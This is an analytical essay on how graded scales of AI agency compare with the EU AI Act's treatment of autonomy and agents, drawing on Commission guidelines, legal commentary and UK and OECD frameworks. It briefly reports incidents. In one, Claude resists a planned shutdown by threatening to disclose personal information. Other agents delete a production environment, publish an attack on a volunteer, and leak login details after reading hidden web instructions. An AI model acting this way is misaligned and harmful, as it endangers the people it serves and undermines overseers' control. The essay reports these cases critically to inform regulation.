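They also call agenticness an "impact multiplier" because it makes the effects of AI more frequent, more pronounced and quicker to arrive. Their radiology example shows that these effects can be helpful or harmful. A tool that only classifies images makes a radiologist slightly more efficient. A more agentic one could also write reports and ask patients follow-up questions, leaving the radiologist time to see many more people. But if it tended to overlook a certain kind of tumour, its reports and questions could repeat the mistake, and the mistake would affect more patients before anyone noticed.

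A high grade suggests that a system's effects could be large, but not whether they will be good or bad. It is therefore a reason to examine the system more closely rather than to assume it is more harmful. Examiners may find that the more agentic version is safer. A rule that always favoured the lower grade would require a medical chatbot to answer from memory even when it could look up the latest guidance.

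### Whether talk of agency hides human responsibility

The critics who call AI agency a myth worry that it hides both developers and workers, including the people who label training data, sometimes for very low pay. Johnson and Verdicchio call one result "sociotechnical blindness", the belief that AI systems developed into their current form without human intervention. A company could exploit this belief by blaming "the agent" for a decision that the company's managers had made possible.

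Chan and colleagues share these concerns but keep agency and responsibility separate, as in their comparison with negligent hiring. They also want people to look beyond individuals to the economic incentives and company cultures that push developers to release systems quickly.

They cite a survey in which most people did not treat fictional AI robots as moral agents and tended to hold the developers responsible. This suggests that the public can separate the two ideas, although answers about fictional robots may not predict what a jury would do after a real accident. Another study they cite found that people in emergencies followed robots into further danger, apparently because they assumed the robots had capable designers. So remembering that humans designed a machine does not protect people if it leads them to trust the machine too much.

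The hiring comparison leaves developers a possible defence. Negligence usually depends on what the employer knew or should have known, so a developer might argue that a highly agentic system was too unpredictable for anyone to foresee the harm. A published grade would weaken that defence, because a company that had graded its own product high on underspecification and directness would have acknowledged that the product might choose unexpected methods and that nobody would check them first.

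Shavit and colleagues' rule that a human entity must always be accountable also helps, since the agent could never be the only party to blame. But the rule covers only direct harm. Shavit and colleagues treat wider effects, such as job losses and many agents failing in the same way, separately and acknowledge that focusing on individual harms may not address them. A tenant who pays slightly too much because thousands of landlords use similar software may not be able to show which company caused the loss, even if the law clearly assigns responsibility for a single agent's mistakes.

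## What the EU AI Act says about autonomy

The EU's AI Act bases most of its duties on what an AI system is used for, and few on how independently it works. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the law regulates AI systems based on the risks they pose, and general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, based on their capabilities. The Act bans some uses of AI systems, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Chatbots and some other systems must meet transparency rules. The Act imposes no duties on the remaining systems, which are the vast majority.

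The EU AI Act includes autonomy in its definition of an AI system, so autonomy helps determine whether the Act applies. In other provisions, the degree of autonomy affects how much oversight a system needs, which uses the European Commission may add to the high-risk list, and which models are subject to extra requirements.

### A condition for being an AI system

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, explains that the quoted phrase means systems must have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention.

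The European Commission first published guidance on this definition in February 2025. The version dated 29 July, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), treats autonomy as a necessary condition, so the Act does not cover software without any, regardless of how much damage it could do. But very little autonomy is required. A system meets this condition even if a person has to enter every input by hand, as long as it then produces an output that nobody controlled manually or specified exactly. Only systems designed to work "solely with full manual human involvement and intervention" fail. A crane that moves only when its operator pulls a lever would fail. A spam filter and a self-driving car both meet the condition, and Article 3(1) does not distinguish between them.

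At one point the guidelines require "some reasonable degree" of independence, which sounds slightly more demanding than the recital. However, they give no example of a system with some independence but too little.

The inference condition excludes much more ordinary software from the definition than the autonomy condition does. The European Commission writes that the two are linked because the ability to infer outputs gives a system its autonomy. If so, a system that meets the inference condition almost certainly meets the autonomy condition too. Several of the Commission's examples of excluded software need no human help while they run. One is a chess program that uses minimax, a method of searching ahead for the move with the best guaranteed result. Another predicts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's. Similarly, the factory robot that repeats programmed movements is probably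 outside the Act, even if it welds unattended all night, because engineers wrote all its rules.

The chess example is debatable, because the same guidelines count search and optimisation methods as inference. Either way, the program's independence from its user doesn't determine whether it is an AI system under the Act.

The guidelines come closer to a scale when they discuss outputs. They describe a recommendation, such as a candidate to hire, as something people will evaluate, and say it becomes a decision if the system applies it automatically. The rent-setting algorithm would therefore produce recommendations if the landlord reviews each price, and decisions if the prices are accepted automatically. Both count as outputs under Article 3(1), so the difference does not affect whether the Act applies.

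### The OECD's wording

The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD ended its 2019 definition of an AI system with a separate sentence, which said that such systems are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. When it revised the definition in 2023, it changed this sentence to say that systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

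The EU took most of its definition from the OECD's 2023 version but kept the older phrase about autonomy and moved it into the main clause. The phrase is therefore part of the Act's test for what counts as an AI system, while in the OECD's text it reads as an observation about how AI systems vary.

Neither text defines the levels of autonomy. Article 3(1) has no numbered scale like the one for self-driving cars, although the phrase "varying levels" suggests one.

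### Why a human reviewer does not change the classification

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do. Or its intended purpose can include a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The list of uses within each area is exhaustive.

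The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) state that, for the uses in Annex III, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". A tool for ranking job applicants is therefore high-risk whether a manager reads every application or none of them.

This rule makes sense because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If having a reviewer took a system out of the high-risk category, a company could avoid the oversight requirement by promising to meet it.

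A coding agent that runs all weekend with nobody watching does not become high-risk for that reason alone. The rent-setting algorithm is probably outside the category too, because the essential-service uses the Act lists concern public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, and emergency calls.

A system's intended purpose is also different from its objectives. The European Commission gives the example of a company's virtual assistant, whose objective might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks. Annex III classifies systems by intended purpose, so two hiring tools fall into the same class even if their objectives are very different, such as predicting job performance and predicting how long people will stay.

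### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a system as not high-risk, despite its Annex III use, if the system meets any one of four conditions. The examples below come from the draft guidelines:

| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Scanning visa documents and filing them in fixed folders | Labelling the documents "useful" or "less useful" |
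| Improving a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Providing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing an official's completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
| Preparatory task | Showing an official the legal provisions that apply to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

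Under each of the conditions, the system should not materially influence a decision. The European Commission, following Recital 53, takes this to mean that the system does not affect the substance, and therefore the outcome, of a decision.

Classification comes closest to the idea of directness of impact here, but it depends more on the system's task than on who approves the result. Software that recommends refusing a benefit does not qualify as preparatory, even if an official signs every refusal, because the Commission considers a specific recommendation decisive. A provider can use the type and degree of human involvement as evidence that the task is minor, but cannot qualify for the exemption just by adding a reviewer.

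The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Most software that scores individuals is therefore ineligible for the exemption, however small its part in the decision.

The exemption's weak point is that providers assess themselves. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before selling the system, and must register the system. The European Commission wants providers to interpret the conditions narrowly, but accepts that a system meeting one of them may be exempt even if some risks remain. Nobody has to assess those risks separately.

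### Agents with no fixed purpose

Classifying systems by intended purpose suits a tool that ranks job applicants, but is harder to apply to the many agents that do whatever their users ask. The draft guidelines address this by looking at how the provider presents the product. If the instructions, contracts and marketing describe a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly where the system's capabilities make them feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service will not help a provider whose advertising promotes that use.

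Suppose a company sells an office agent that can read documents and send emails, and advertises that it can "handle any task". A customer could easily use it to screen job applicants, so it would probably be high-risk under the draft, even if nobody designed it for hiring. The same agent would not be high-risk if the company sold it only for booking meeting rooms and described it that way everywhere.

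This makes capability matter again in a classification officially based on purpose. The more an agent can do, the more high-risk uses are feasible, and the more of them its provider has to exclude. If the Commission keeps this passage, it may bring more agents into the high-risk category than any provision that mentions autonomy.

Responsibility can also move to the customer. An employer who turns a general assistant that is not high-risk into a tool for ranking applicants has changed its intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties.

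The European Commission's draft treats combined AI systems as a single system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about someone. It explicitly extends this principle to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A hiring agent, for example, might have one component that extracts qualifications from CVs, a second that scores them and a third that sends rejections. The first might be exempt on its own as a narrow procedural task, but not as part of this agent. Companies therefore cannot avoid the rules by splitting an agent into narrow components. A procedural component can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the decision.

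The draft is inconsistent about how broadly this applies. The main passage covers agentic systems only if their parts together serve a high-risk purpose. A later passage, which cites a paragraph on a different subject, can be read as denying the exemption to any component of an agentic system. The narrower reading makes more sense, because the broader one could deny the exemption to a program that detects duplicate documents merely because an agent calls it.

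None of this is settled. The consultation closed in July 2026, and Legal 500 reported on 20 November that the Commission had not yet adopted the final guidelines. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, writes that the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of the year. The final guidelines on transparency have already appeared in the EU's Official Journal, on 12 November, according to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026). Even final guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

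### Oversight in proportion to autonomy

Once a system is high-risk, its degree of autonomy affects the oversight it needs. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system. The provider can build these measures into the product or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

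The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

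For example, two employers might use the same model to assess applicants. One uses it to suggest a shortlist, while the other lets it reject applicants and email them without human approval. Both systems are high-risk, but the second acts more autonomously and should have stronger oversight, such as a day's delay before each rejection goes out so that someone can check a sample.

Article 14 does not specify how much more oversight the second employer needs. It lists three factors but gives no scale for any of them and no way to weigh them against each other. The provider also has to identify the measures before the product goes on the market, when it may not know how much freedom each customer will give the agent. The safest approach would be to plan for the most autonomous setting the product allows.

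Some of the requirements are easier to meet for a system that produces scores than for one that takes actions. An official can ignore a credit score but can't take back an email that an agent has already sent. Stopping an agent can also be difficult, because halting it halfway through moving records between two databases may leave both incomplete. Stopping it safely might mean letting it finish the transfer or undo it.

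Article 14 sets a minimum number of human reviewers only for remote biometric identification, and bases this requirement on the system's use rather than its level of autonomy. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

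### Adding uses to the high-risk list

The European Commission can add uses to Annex III through a delegated act, a law it adopts under powers granted by the AI Act. It must also review the list every year. Before adding a use, the Commission must consider the factors in Article 7(2). These include how autonomously the systems act, whether a person can override a decision or recommendation that might cause harm, the extent of the possible harm, and how easily someone could correct it.

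Article 7 uses autonomy to help classify a whole category of uses, not to grade individual products. If the Commission became worried about software that sets rents automatically, it could count the lack of human control as a reason for listing that use. But the new entry would also cover software whose rents landlords review, unless the wording excluded it. The Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas, so it would probably have to argue that housing is an essential private service.

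### Autonomy in general-purpose models

The degree of autonomy matters more in the rules for models. Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable general models, have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, but the European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, listed in Annex XIII. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that under point (e) of that annex, factors such as a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools "can be decisive".

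Autonomy can therefore move a model into a stricter category, which it cannot do for a system under Annex III. A regulator could designate a fairly small model that worked unusually well as an agent. The Commission gives no threshold for autonomy, so a developer cannot calculate whether its model is autonomous enough to qualify. The designation applies to the model, although much of an agent's autonomy depends on the permissions its deployer sets.

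Providers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce the risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, describes how. The Commission lists these passages of its Safety and Security chapter as examples of how the duties cover autonomy and agents:

| Passage | Subject |
|---|---|
| Appendix 1.3.1, points 5 and 7 | The model's ability to operate autonomously and to plan over long periods |
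| Appendix 1.3.3, points 1, 4 and 12 | Its access to tools, the level of human oversight, and its interactions with other AI systems |
| Appendix 3.2, second paragraph | Testing the model with suitable tools and supporting software |
| Measure 5.1, point 7 | Safety measures for settings in which agents interact |

The Code treats operating alone, planning, tools and oversight as separate sources of risk, whereas Article 14 refers only to a "level of autonomy". The Code gives providers a list of things to examine but sets no minimum or maximum levels.

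Signing the Code also gives a company less legal protection than following a harmonised standard, a technical standard that supports an EU law. The European Parliament points out that only harmonised standards create a presumption that a company complies. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

### The Commission's position on agents

The European Commission considers a separate category for agents unnecessary because the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are "sufficient to cover AI agents". An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is also an AI system because it usually has some form of interface. The Commission finds broad agreement that an agent must be able to process input from its environment and act on it, for example by calling a function in another program.

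The Commission is right that the Act covers agents, because the bar for autonomy is so low that practically any agent built on a language model will meet the definition of an AI system. But the Act can still impose few duties on such a system. For example, a coding agent that has its owner's passwords but is sold only for software work would usually have to meet the transparency rules and avoid the prohibited practices, but no rule about stop buttons would apply to it. The provider of its underlying model would have separate duties.

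The prohibitions on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities are particularly relevant, and they apply at every level of autonomy. The Commission suggests that developers may have to design safeguards into their agents to comply.

The position may change, since the Commission describes its regulatory considerations as "only preliminary at this stage". Its AI Office will consider developing strategies for the risks of agents if necessary, and the Commission has included the evaluation of agents' safety and security in a call for tenders.

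The Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that amended the Act in 2026, changed who supervises some agents. Legal 500 reports that the AI Office now has exclusive authority over systems built on a general-purpose model if the same provider developed both, with some exceptions. A model developer's own coding agent would normally fall under the AI Office, while a similar agent that another firm built on the same model could fall under a national authority. For high-risk systems, the Omnibus also requires written agreements with suppliers of models, tools and components, which could help establish who controls which parts of an agent.

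### When the rules apply

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), published on 3 December, gives the same new dates for them as the Commission:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definition of an AI system and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
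| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, originally due on 2 August 2027 |

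The definition and the rules for models already apply, but no provider has to match oversight to a system's autonomy under Article 14 until December 2027. The delay is partly due to late technical standards for high-risk systems. The European Parliament reports that only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The new dates do not depend on the remaining standards being ready.

High-risk systems put on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company could therefore start selling a hiring agent in November 2027 and avoid Article 14 until it changed the design significantly. Developers often give agents new tools or replace the underlying model, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether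 authorities count those updates as significant.

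## The AI Act compared with the graded frameworks

The AI Act classifies most systems by the purpose their provider intends, while the graded frameworks describe how a system operates. The two overlap where the Act addresses properties that the frameworks also describe. The table lists the four characteristics from Chan and colleagues, plus limited supervision, with the Act's nearest provision for each.

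| Dimension | Nearest provision | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Limited supervision | Article 14, on human oversight | Close, but only for high-risk systems |
| Directness of impact | Article 6(3), which exempts systems that do not materially influence decisions | Partial |
| Long-term planning | Appendix 1.3.1 of the voluntary Code of Practice | Close, but only for the most capable models |
| Goal-directedness | "Explicit or implicit objectives" in Article 3(1) | Very weak |
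| Underspecification | "Intended purpose" in Article 3(12) | The two tend to conflict |

### How well the provisions match

Article 14 is the closest match because it ties the amount of oversight to a system's level of autonomy. However, complying with it can lower a system's grade, because the grade reflects how little supervision the system gets and Article 14 requires the provider to arrange supervision. If a hiring agent at A.4 gains a human check before each rejection goes out, it may fall to A.3. A regulator should grade the system as it would run without the oversight measures. Otherwise, the lower grade could make those measures seem unnecessary.

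Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels could provide the scale that Article 14 lacks, most likely through a technical standard. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the draft standard on risk management already requires providers to consider a system's autonomy when they identify its risks.

Directness of impact depends on whether a system affects the world without a human intermediary, whereas the Article 6(3) exemption depends on whether its output affects the substance of a decision. The European Commission's employment examples show that the two criteria can give different results. Software that arranges interviews and sends candidates reminders acts directly, but it is exempt because its task is purely logistical. A tool that ranks applicants is high-risk even though recruiters can override it.

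Article 6(3) is the better test when human review is nominal. One of the European Commission's examples is a background-check tool that labels some applicants "high risk". A person is supposed to review the results, but employers may exclude those applicants before anyone opens their files, so the Commission considers the tool's influence material. But Article 6(3) concerns only the uses listed in Annex III, so it doesn't help with a coding agent that deletes a database. Such an agent can do a lot of damage without making decisions about people.

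The Code of Practice covers planning more directly, since it lists planning over long periods among the things developers should examine. *Regulating AI Agents* suggests that a developer might have to let an agent manage customer requests for an extended period and watch whether it starts to pursue its objective in harmful ways as conditions change. Such a test would reveal more about planning than a time horizon does. But the developer tests the model before anyone knows how each customer will set it up, including whether the agent can keep notes between tasks.

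The AI Act has almost no counterpart to goal-directedness. Article 3(1) requires a system to have objectives, but an agent that gives up at the first obstacle meets this condition as fully as one that tries every way around it. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude had access to the emails of a simulated company and a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. Claude learned that the company's leaders planned to shut it down and threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan. The objective was explicit and harmless, and the danger came from how Claude pursued it.

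Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust, but *Regulating AI Agents* argues that this mainly covers technical faults and largely leaves out agents that pursue their goals in unintended ways. The Code comes closer to covering such agents because it includes loss of control among the four risks that providers of the most capable models must always assess. The other three are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm.

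### Intended purpose and open-ended goals

A provider can specify what a system is for without specifying how it should do the task. For example, a company can sell a tool only for hiring and let it work out how to compare applicants. Underspecification conflicts with intended purpose when the system's choice of method also gives it a new use.

Suppose a manager tells an office agent to reduce staff turnover. The agent might suggest a better holiday policy, or it might use employees' records to score how likely each is to leave, then recommend whom to promote. Evaluating employees for promotion is a high-risk use, but neither the provider nor the manager chose it. Article 25 passes the provider's duties to whoever gives a system a high-risk purpose, and its drafters seem to have assumed that a person would choose the new use. A court might well hold the manager's company responsible anyway,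 because the company set the goal and acted on the results.

The European Commission's draft guidelines also say that a provider must assess the intended use before the system goes on the market. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes the dilemma this creates for companies that sell general-purpose agent platforms. They can restrict the intended purpose by contract and by technical means, or they can design for the strictest category they can foresee. For goals like the manager's, technical limits are more reliable than a contract, because the customer bound by the contract may not know which method the agent will choose. An agent without access to personnel records cannot use them to score employees.

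### One assistant, two jobs

Suppose a firm with 12 employees buys a newly released assistant in 2028, when the rules for Annex III uses will apply. The vendor sells it for office administration and clearly excludes recruitment in all its materials. The firm connects it to email, a calendar, shared files and a company card, and uses it to book travel. Three months later, the owner asks it to read 80 job applications, rank them, invite the top five applicants to interview and reject the rest.

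| | Booking travel | Screening applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | High: it chooses the flights and hotels | High: it chooses how to compare people |
| Directness of impact | High: it pays for the bookings | High: it sends the rejections |
| Goal-directedness | High | High |
| Long-term planning | Medium: the hotel depends on the flight | Medium: the invitations depend on the ranking |
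| Limited supervision | High: the owner checks only the monthly card bill | High: the owner sees only the five finalists |
| Class under the Act | Not high-risk | High-risk |
| Who has the provider's duties | The vendor | Probably the firm |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades would hardly change either, because the firm is using the same system with the same tools.

The European Commission describes a similar travel tool that supports logistics and budgeting but has no role in evaluating, promoting or dismissing staff. That tool only suggests options, and employees can choose others within company policy. The assistant in this example books the trips itself, but that does not make booking travel a listed use. Ranking applicants is a listed use, and the exemption for minor tasks does not apply because the assistant evaluates people from their personal data.

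The Act handles the assistant's move from booking travel to screening job applicants better than the grades do, because none of the five grades records what is at stake or for whom. If the assistant books a bad hotel, the firm loses some money and the traveller notices that night. An applicant it unfairly rejects loses a chance of a job and may have no way to tell that anything went wrong.

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) warns that a firm can take on a provider's obligations under the AI Act just by creating an agent to sift CVs. The firm would then have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and show that the system meets the Act's requirements, although it did not build the underlying software and probably cannot inspect it.

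The 2026 amendments to Article 25(2) require the original provider to help in such cases. *Regulating AI Agents* lists what the provider must supply: technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for a high-risk use. A vendor that uses such a statement to keep its product out of the high-risk category may therefore leave the firm to comply without its help.

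That is a reasonable way to discourage customers from ignoring a clear warning, but it works only if the owner knows the rule. She installed no software and signed no new contract before screening applicants. Neither the vendor nor a regulator has an obvious way to notice that the firm has become a provider.

If the vendor had not consistently excluded hiring, the assistant would probably have been high-risk from the start, even for customers who only booked travel. The vendor would then have the provider's duties, and the firm the lighter duties of a deployer. The wording of the vendor's brochure can therefore change both the legal class and the responsible party, even when the software and its use stay the same.

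### A highly agentic system with few duties

A coding agent with internet access and credentials ranks high on nearly every dimension of the graded frameworks. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists only one set of AI Act requirements for this kind of agent, the transparency rules. The paper lists an agent that monitors and repairs IT systems as high-risk if that agent manages critical infrastructure, although both agents could have permission to delete the same server.

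*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes two incidents that show what agents in unlisted uses can do. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment, causing a 13-hour regional outage at the company's cloud business. In February 2026, an agent using OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, offered a contribution to a software project. When a volunteer rejected the contribution, the agent wrote and published an article attacking him. If a company sold such an agent only for programming, Article 14 would not require a stop button.

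A rule that required an independent way to stop any system graded at least A.3 and E.3 would probably cover both of these agents. It would also cover the travel-booking assistant, where less is at stake, but the added burden would be small because the firm could comply by making sure someone can cancel the assistant's card and passwords. Applying all the high-risk rules to every coding agent would be far more burdensome. Grades are therefore better suited to triggering a few easy-to-meet safeguards, such as logs and limits on permissions, than the whole set of high-risk duties.

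### The case that the Act is not ready

*Regulating AI Agents*, which Gardhouse and Oueslati wrote with Noam Kolt, identifies three assumptions behind the Act. Its drafters assumed that people can draw a boundary around a system when they deploy it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that clearly defined parties can divide the responsibility. Gardhouse and Oueslati conclude that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. Their argument can be put in five steps:

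1. An agent's behaviour depends heavily on where it works and can change after deployment.
2. The Act relies mainly on assessments that providers make before a system goes on sale.
3. Its requirements suit systems whose outputs people can mark right or wrong and whose actions they can stop or reverse.
4. Deployers control an agent's tools and permissions but have few duties.
5. The Act will therefore miss many of the harms that agents cause.

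Good evidence supports the first step. Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its office, and Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that a later version did much better in the same office but lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An assessment done only at Anthropic would have overestimated the later version.

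The claim about assessments before sale is true of classification but too strong for the duties that follow. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks throughout the system's life. But it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying information, so it may not cover harms that arise from how a particular customer uses an agent.

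*AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that high-risk agents cannot currently satisfy the Act if their behaviour drifts after deployment in ways that nobody can trace. On this view, the Act is too strict for some agents to be on the market, whereas Gardhouse and Oueslati mostly worry that it is too weak. Keeping agents with untraceable drift out of hiring seems sensible, and seems little evidence that the law is unprepared.

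The third step is partly right. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that Article 15's accuracy requirement makes little sense for an agent that allocates housing assistance, because the agent has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and there may be no single correct answer. A human housing officer faces the same problem, but her manager can still check whether she followed the rules and treated similar cases alike. A technical standard could measure an agent's accuracy in the same way.

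They also object that the attacks the Act names, such as data poisoning and adversarial examples, do not include hidden instructions that an agent reads on a web page. In one incident, such instructions made an agent send its user's login details to an outside server. But adversarial examples are inputs designed to mislead a model, and hidden instructions arguably fit that description.

Their objection to the stop button is harder to answer. An agent may complete an irreversible transaction before even an attentive overseer can react. Gardhouse and Oueslati want more attention paid to automatic logging and the detection of unusual behaviour. Article 14 lets providers build oversight measures into the product, so a standard could include both without a change in the law. A delay before each large payment would also help, because it would give the overseer time to stop it.

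The point about deployers is the most convincing. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that deployers' only duties relevant to a high-risk system's performance are to keep logs and monitor it, although they decide whether an agent can spend money or delete files. The Act's main tool against unfair decisions is an assessment of the system's impact on fundamental rights, but Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that private employment systems are exempt from it. The firm in the earlier example could rank its 80 applicants without doing this assessment.

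*Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* is a talk from The Future Society, the non-profit where Gardhouse and Oueslati work. It assigns particular responsibility to model providers because they have more expertise and resources. This is compatible with stricter duties for deployers, because a provider can make a model less likely to attempt a harmful action, while a deployer can often make the action impossible.

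The conclusion therefore holds for agents in unlisted uses, but less clearly for those in high-risk uses, where good standards could close many of the gaps. Gardhouse and Oueslati also propose milder remedies than their title suggests. They want standards that address agents explicitly, and guidance from the AI Office on questions such as who must deal with risks that arise only when several agents interact, but they do not ask for a new legal category. They wrote two weeks before the European Commission published its draft guidelines on classification, which *Regulating AI Agents* now says provide "much-needed clarity" about general-purpose systems.

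*A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) goes further. It proposes distinct obligations for agents as AI systems and more oversight of the software that coordinates several agents. For contracts, it proposes a "traffic light" system that authorises tasks according to their risk, and a list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. An assistant might then be free to buy a train ticket but need approval to sign a lease. Grading the task instead of the agent would avoid giving one grade to an assistant that does both.

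### The case for regulating by use

The European Commission maintains that the existing definitions cover agents. There are also good arguments that classification by use is the right way to regulate them, though that is a separate question.

One advantage of regulating by use is certainty. The owner of the small firm can tell that she is ranking job applicants, but she would need help to decide whether her assistant is A.3 or A.4, and two experts might disagree. A rule based on use is also easier to explain to the people it protects. The advantage is smaller for general-purpose agents, because their class under the Act can depend on how the vendor words its documents.

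Another argument is technology neutrality. *AI Agents Under EU Law* says that lawmakers chose a definition based on what systems do to avoid having to keep updating it as designs changed. A job applicant who is unfairly rejected has the same complaint whether the decision came from an agent or a simple scoring program. A law written around agents would have had to define "agent", and companies could have disputed that definition in every case. The Act is not completely neutral, since the amount of computing used in training can put a model in the systemic-risk category.

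Classification by use is also harder to game in some ways. A company can lower a product's grades by adding an approval button or splitting one agent into several. Neither change would normally alter the product's class under the draft guidelines.

But a company can manipulate the intended purpose by changing its documents. The draft guidelines address a vendor whose advertising contradicts its terms of service. They do less about a vendor that excludes hiring in all its documents but expects some customers to use the product for it anyway, because the European Commission defines foreseeable misuse as outside the intended purpose. Adding a real approval step to lower a product's grade under a graded framework probably makes the product safer, while adding a sentence to the manual mainly shifts responsibility to customers.

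These arguments are good reasons to keep use as the main basis for classification, but weaker reasons to make it the only one. A coding agent that can delete a company's servers is dangerous whatever its stated purpose.

### Whether the model rules closed the gap

The Act was still a draft in June 2023, when Chan and colleagues wrote that developers were deploying new types of algorithmic systems "often without strong regulatory barriers". The original draft would have done little to change this for agents. Hacker and Holweg explain that it relied on systems having an intended purpose and could not accommodate general-purpose models, which have no predetermined use. An agent built on such a model could have escaped most of the duties unless someone sold it for a listed use. Lawmakers added the separate rules for models later in the negotiations.

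The complaint is now partly out of date for agents built on the most capable models, because the developers of those models must assess and reduce systemic risks. It still applies to the agents themselves, since the coding agent's provider has few duties of its own.

The model rules also do not cover some of Chan and colleagues' examples, because rent-setting software and a video recommender trained by reinforcement learning need not contain a general-purpose model. Setting rents and recommending videos are not listed uses either, so the Act would restrict these systems mainly if they violated one of its prohibitions, such as the one on harmful manipulation.

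## Autonomy and agents in other laws and official guidance

In early 2026, three official bodies outside the EU institutions published scales for grading AI agents, but none of the scales imposes legal duties. Laws that do impose duties mostly use a yes-or-no test, such as whether anyone was supervising the system.

### The UK's five levels

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together Britain's regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), published on 31 March, sorts AI services into five levels:

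| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Tool | Reacts to one request at a time, such as summarising a document, with no initiative, memory or outside actions |
| Assistant | Plans a few steps, uses approved tools and proposes next moves, but leaves the user to carry them out |
| Operator | Handles a limited workflow from start to finish once authorised, such as submitting an expense claim |
| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates work without constant prompts, but needs approval for high-impact decisions |
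| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help |

The DRCF cites Feng and colleagues' scale but uses some of its terms differently. Feng's scale uses "operator" and "collaborator" for the user's roles at the two lowest levels of autonomy, while the DRCF uses them to describe the agent at its third and fourth levels. An "operator-level" agent could therefore be either one that the user directs step by step or one that files expense claims alone.

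The levels also combine several properties, since each step up requires more initiative, memory, tool use and coordination. The factory robot does not fit any level. It has no more initiative than a tool, but it welds car doors, and a tool takes no outside actions.

In March the DRCF placed most products at the assistant or operator level and considered the top two levels mostly theoretical. The collaborator level already looks less theoretical, because a coding agent that works through a long job without constant prompts comes close to it, though a user still has to start the job.

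### The OECD's four levels of action

The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a working paper from February 2026, compares existing definitions of agents. PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is* reports that the paper describes four levels of "action autonomy":

- **None:** the system recommends an action, and only a human decides whether to take it.
- **Low:** the system proceeds only if a human approves.
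- **Medium:** the system acts unless a human stops it.
- **High:** the system acts without human involvement.

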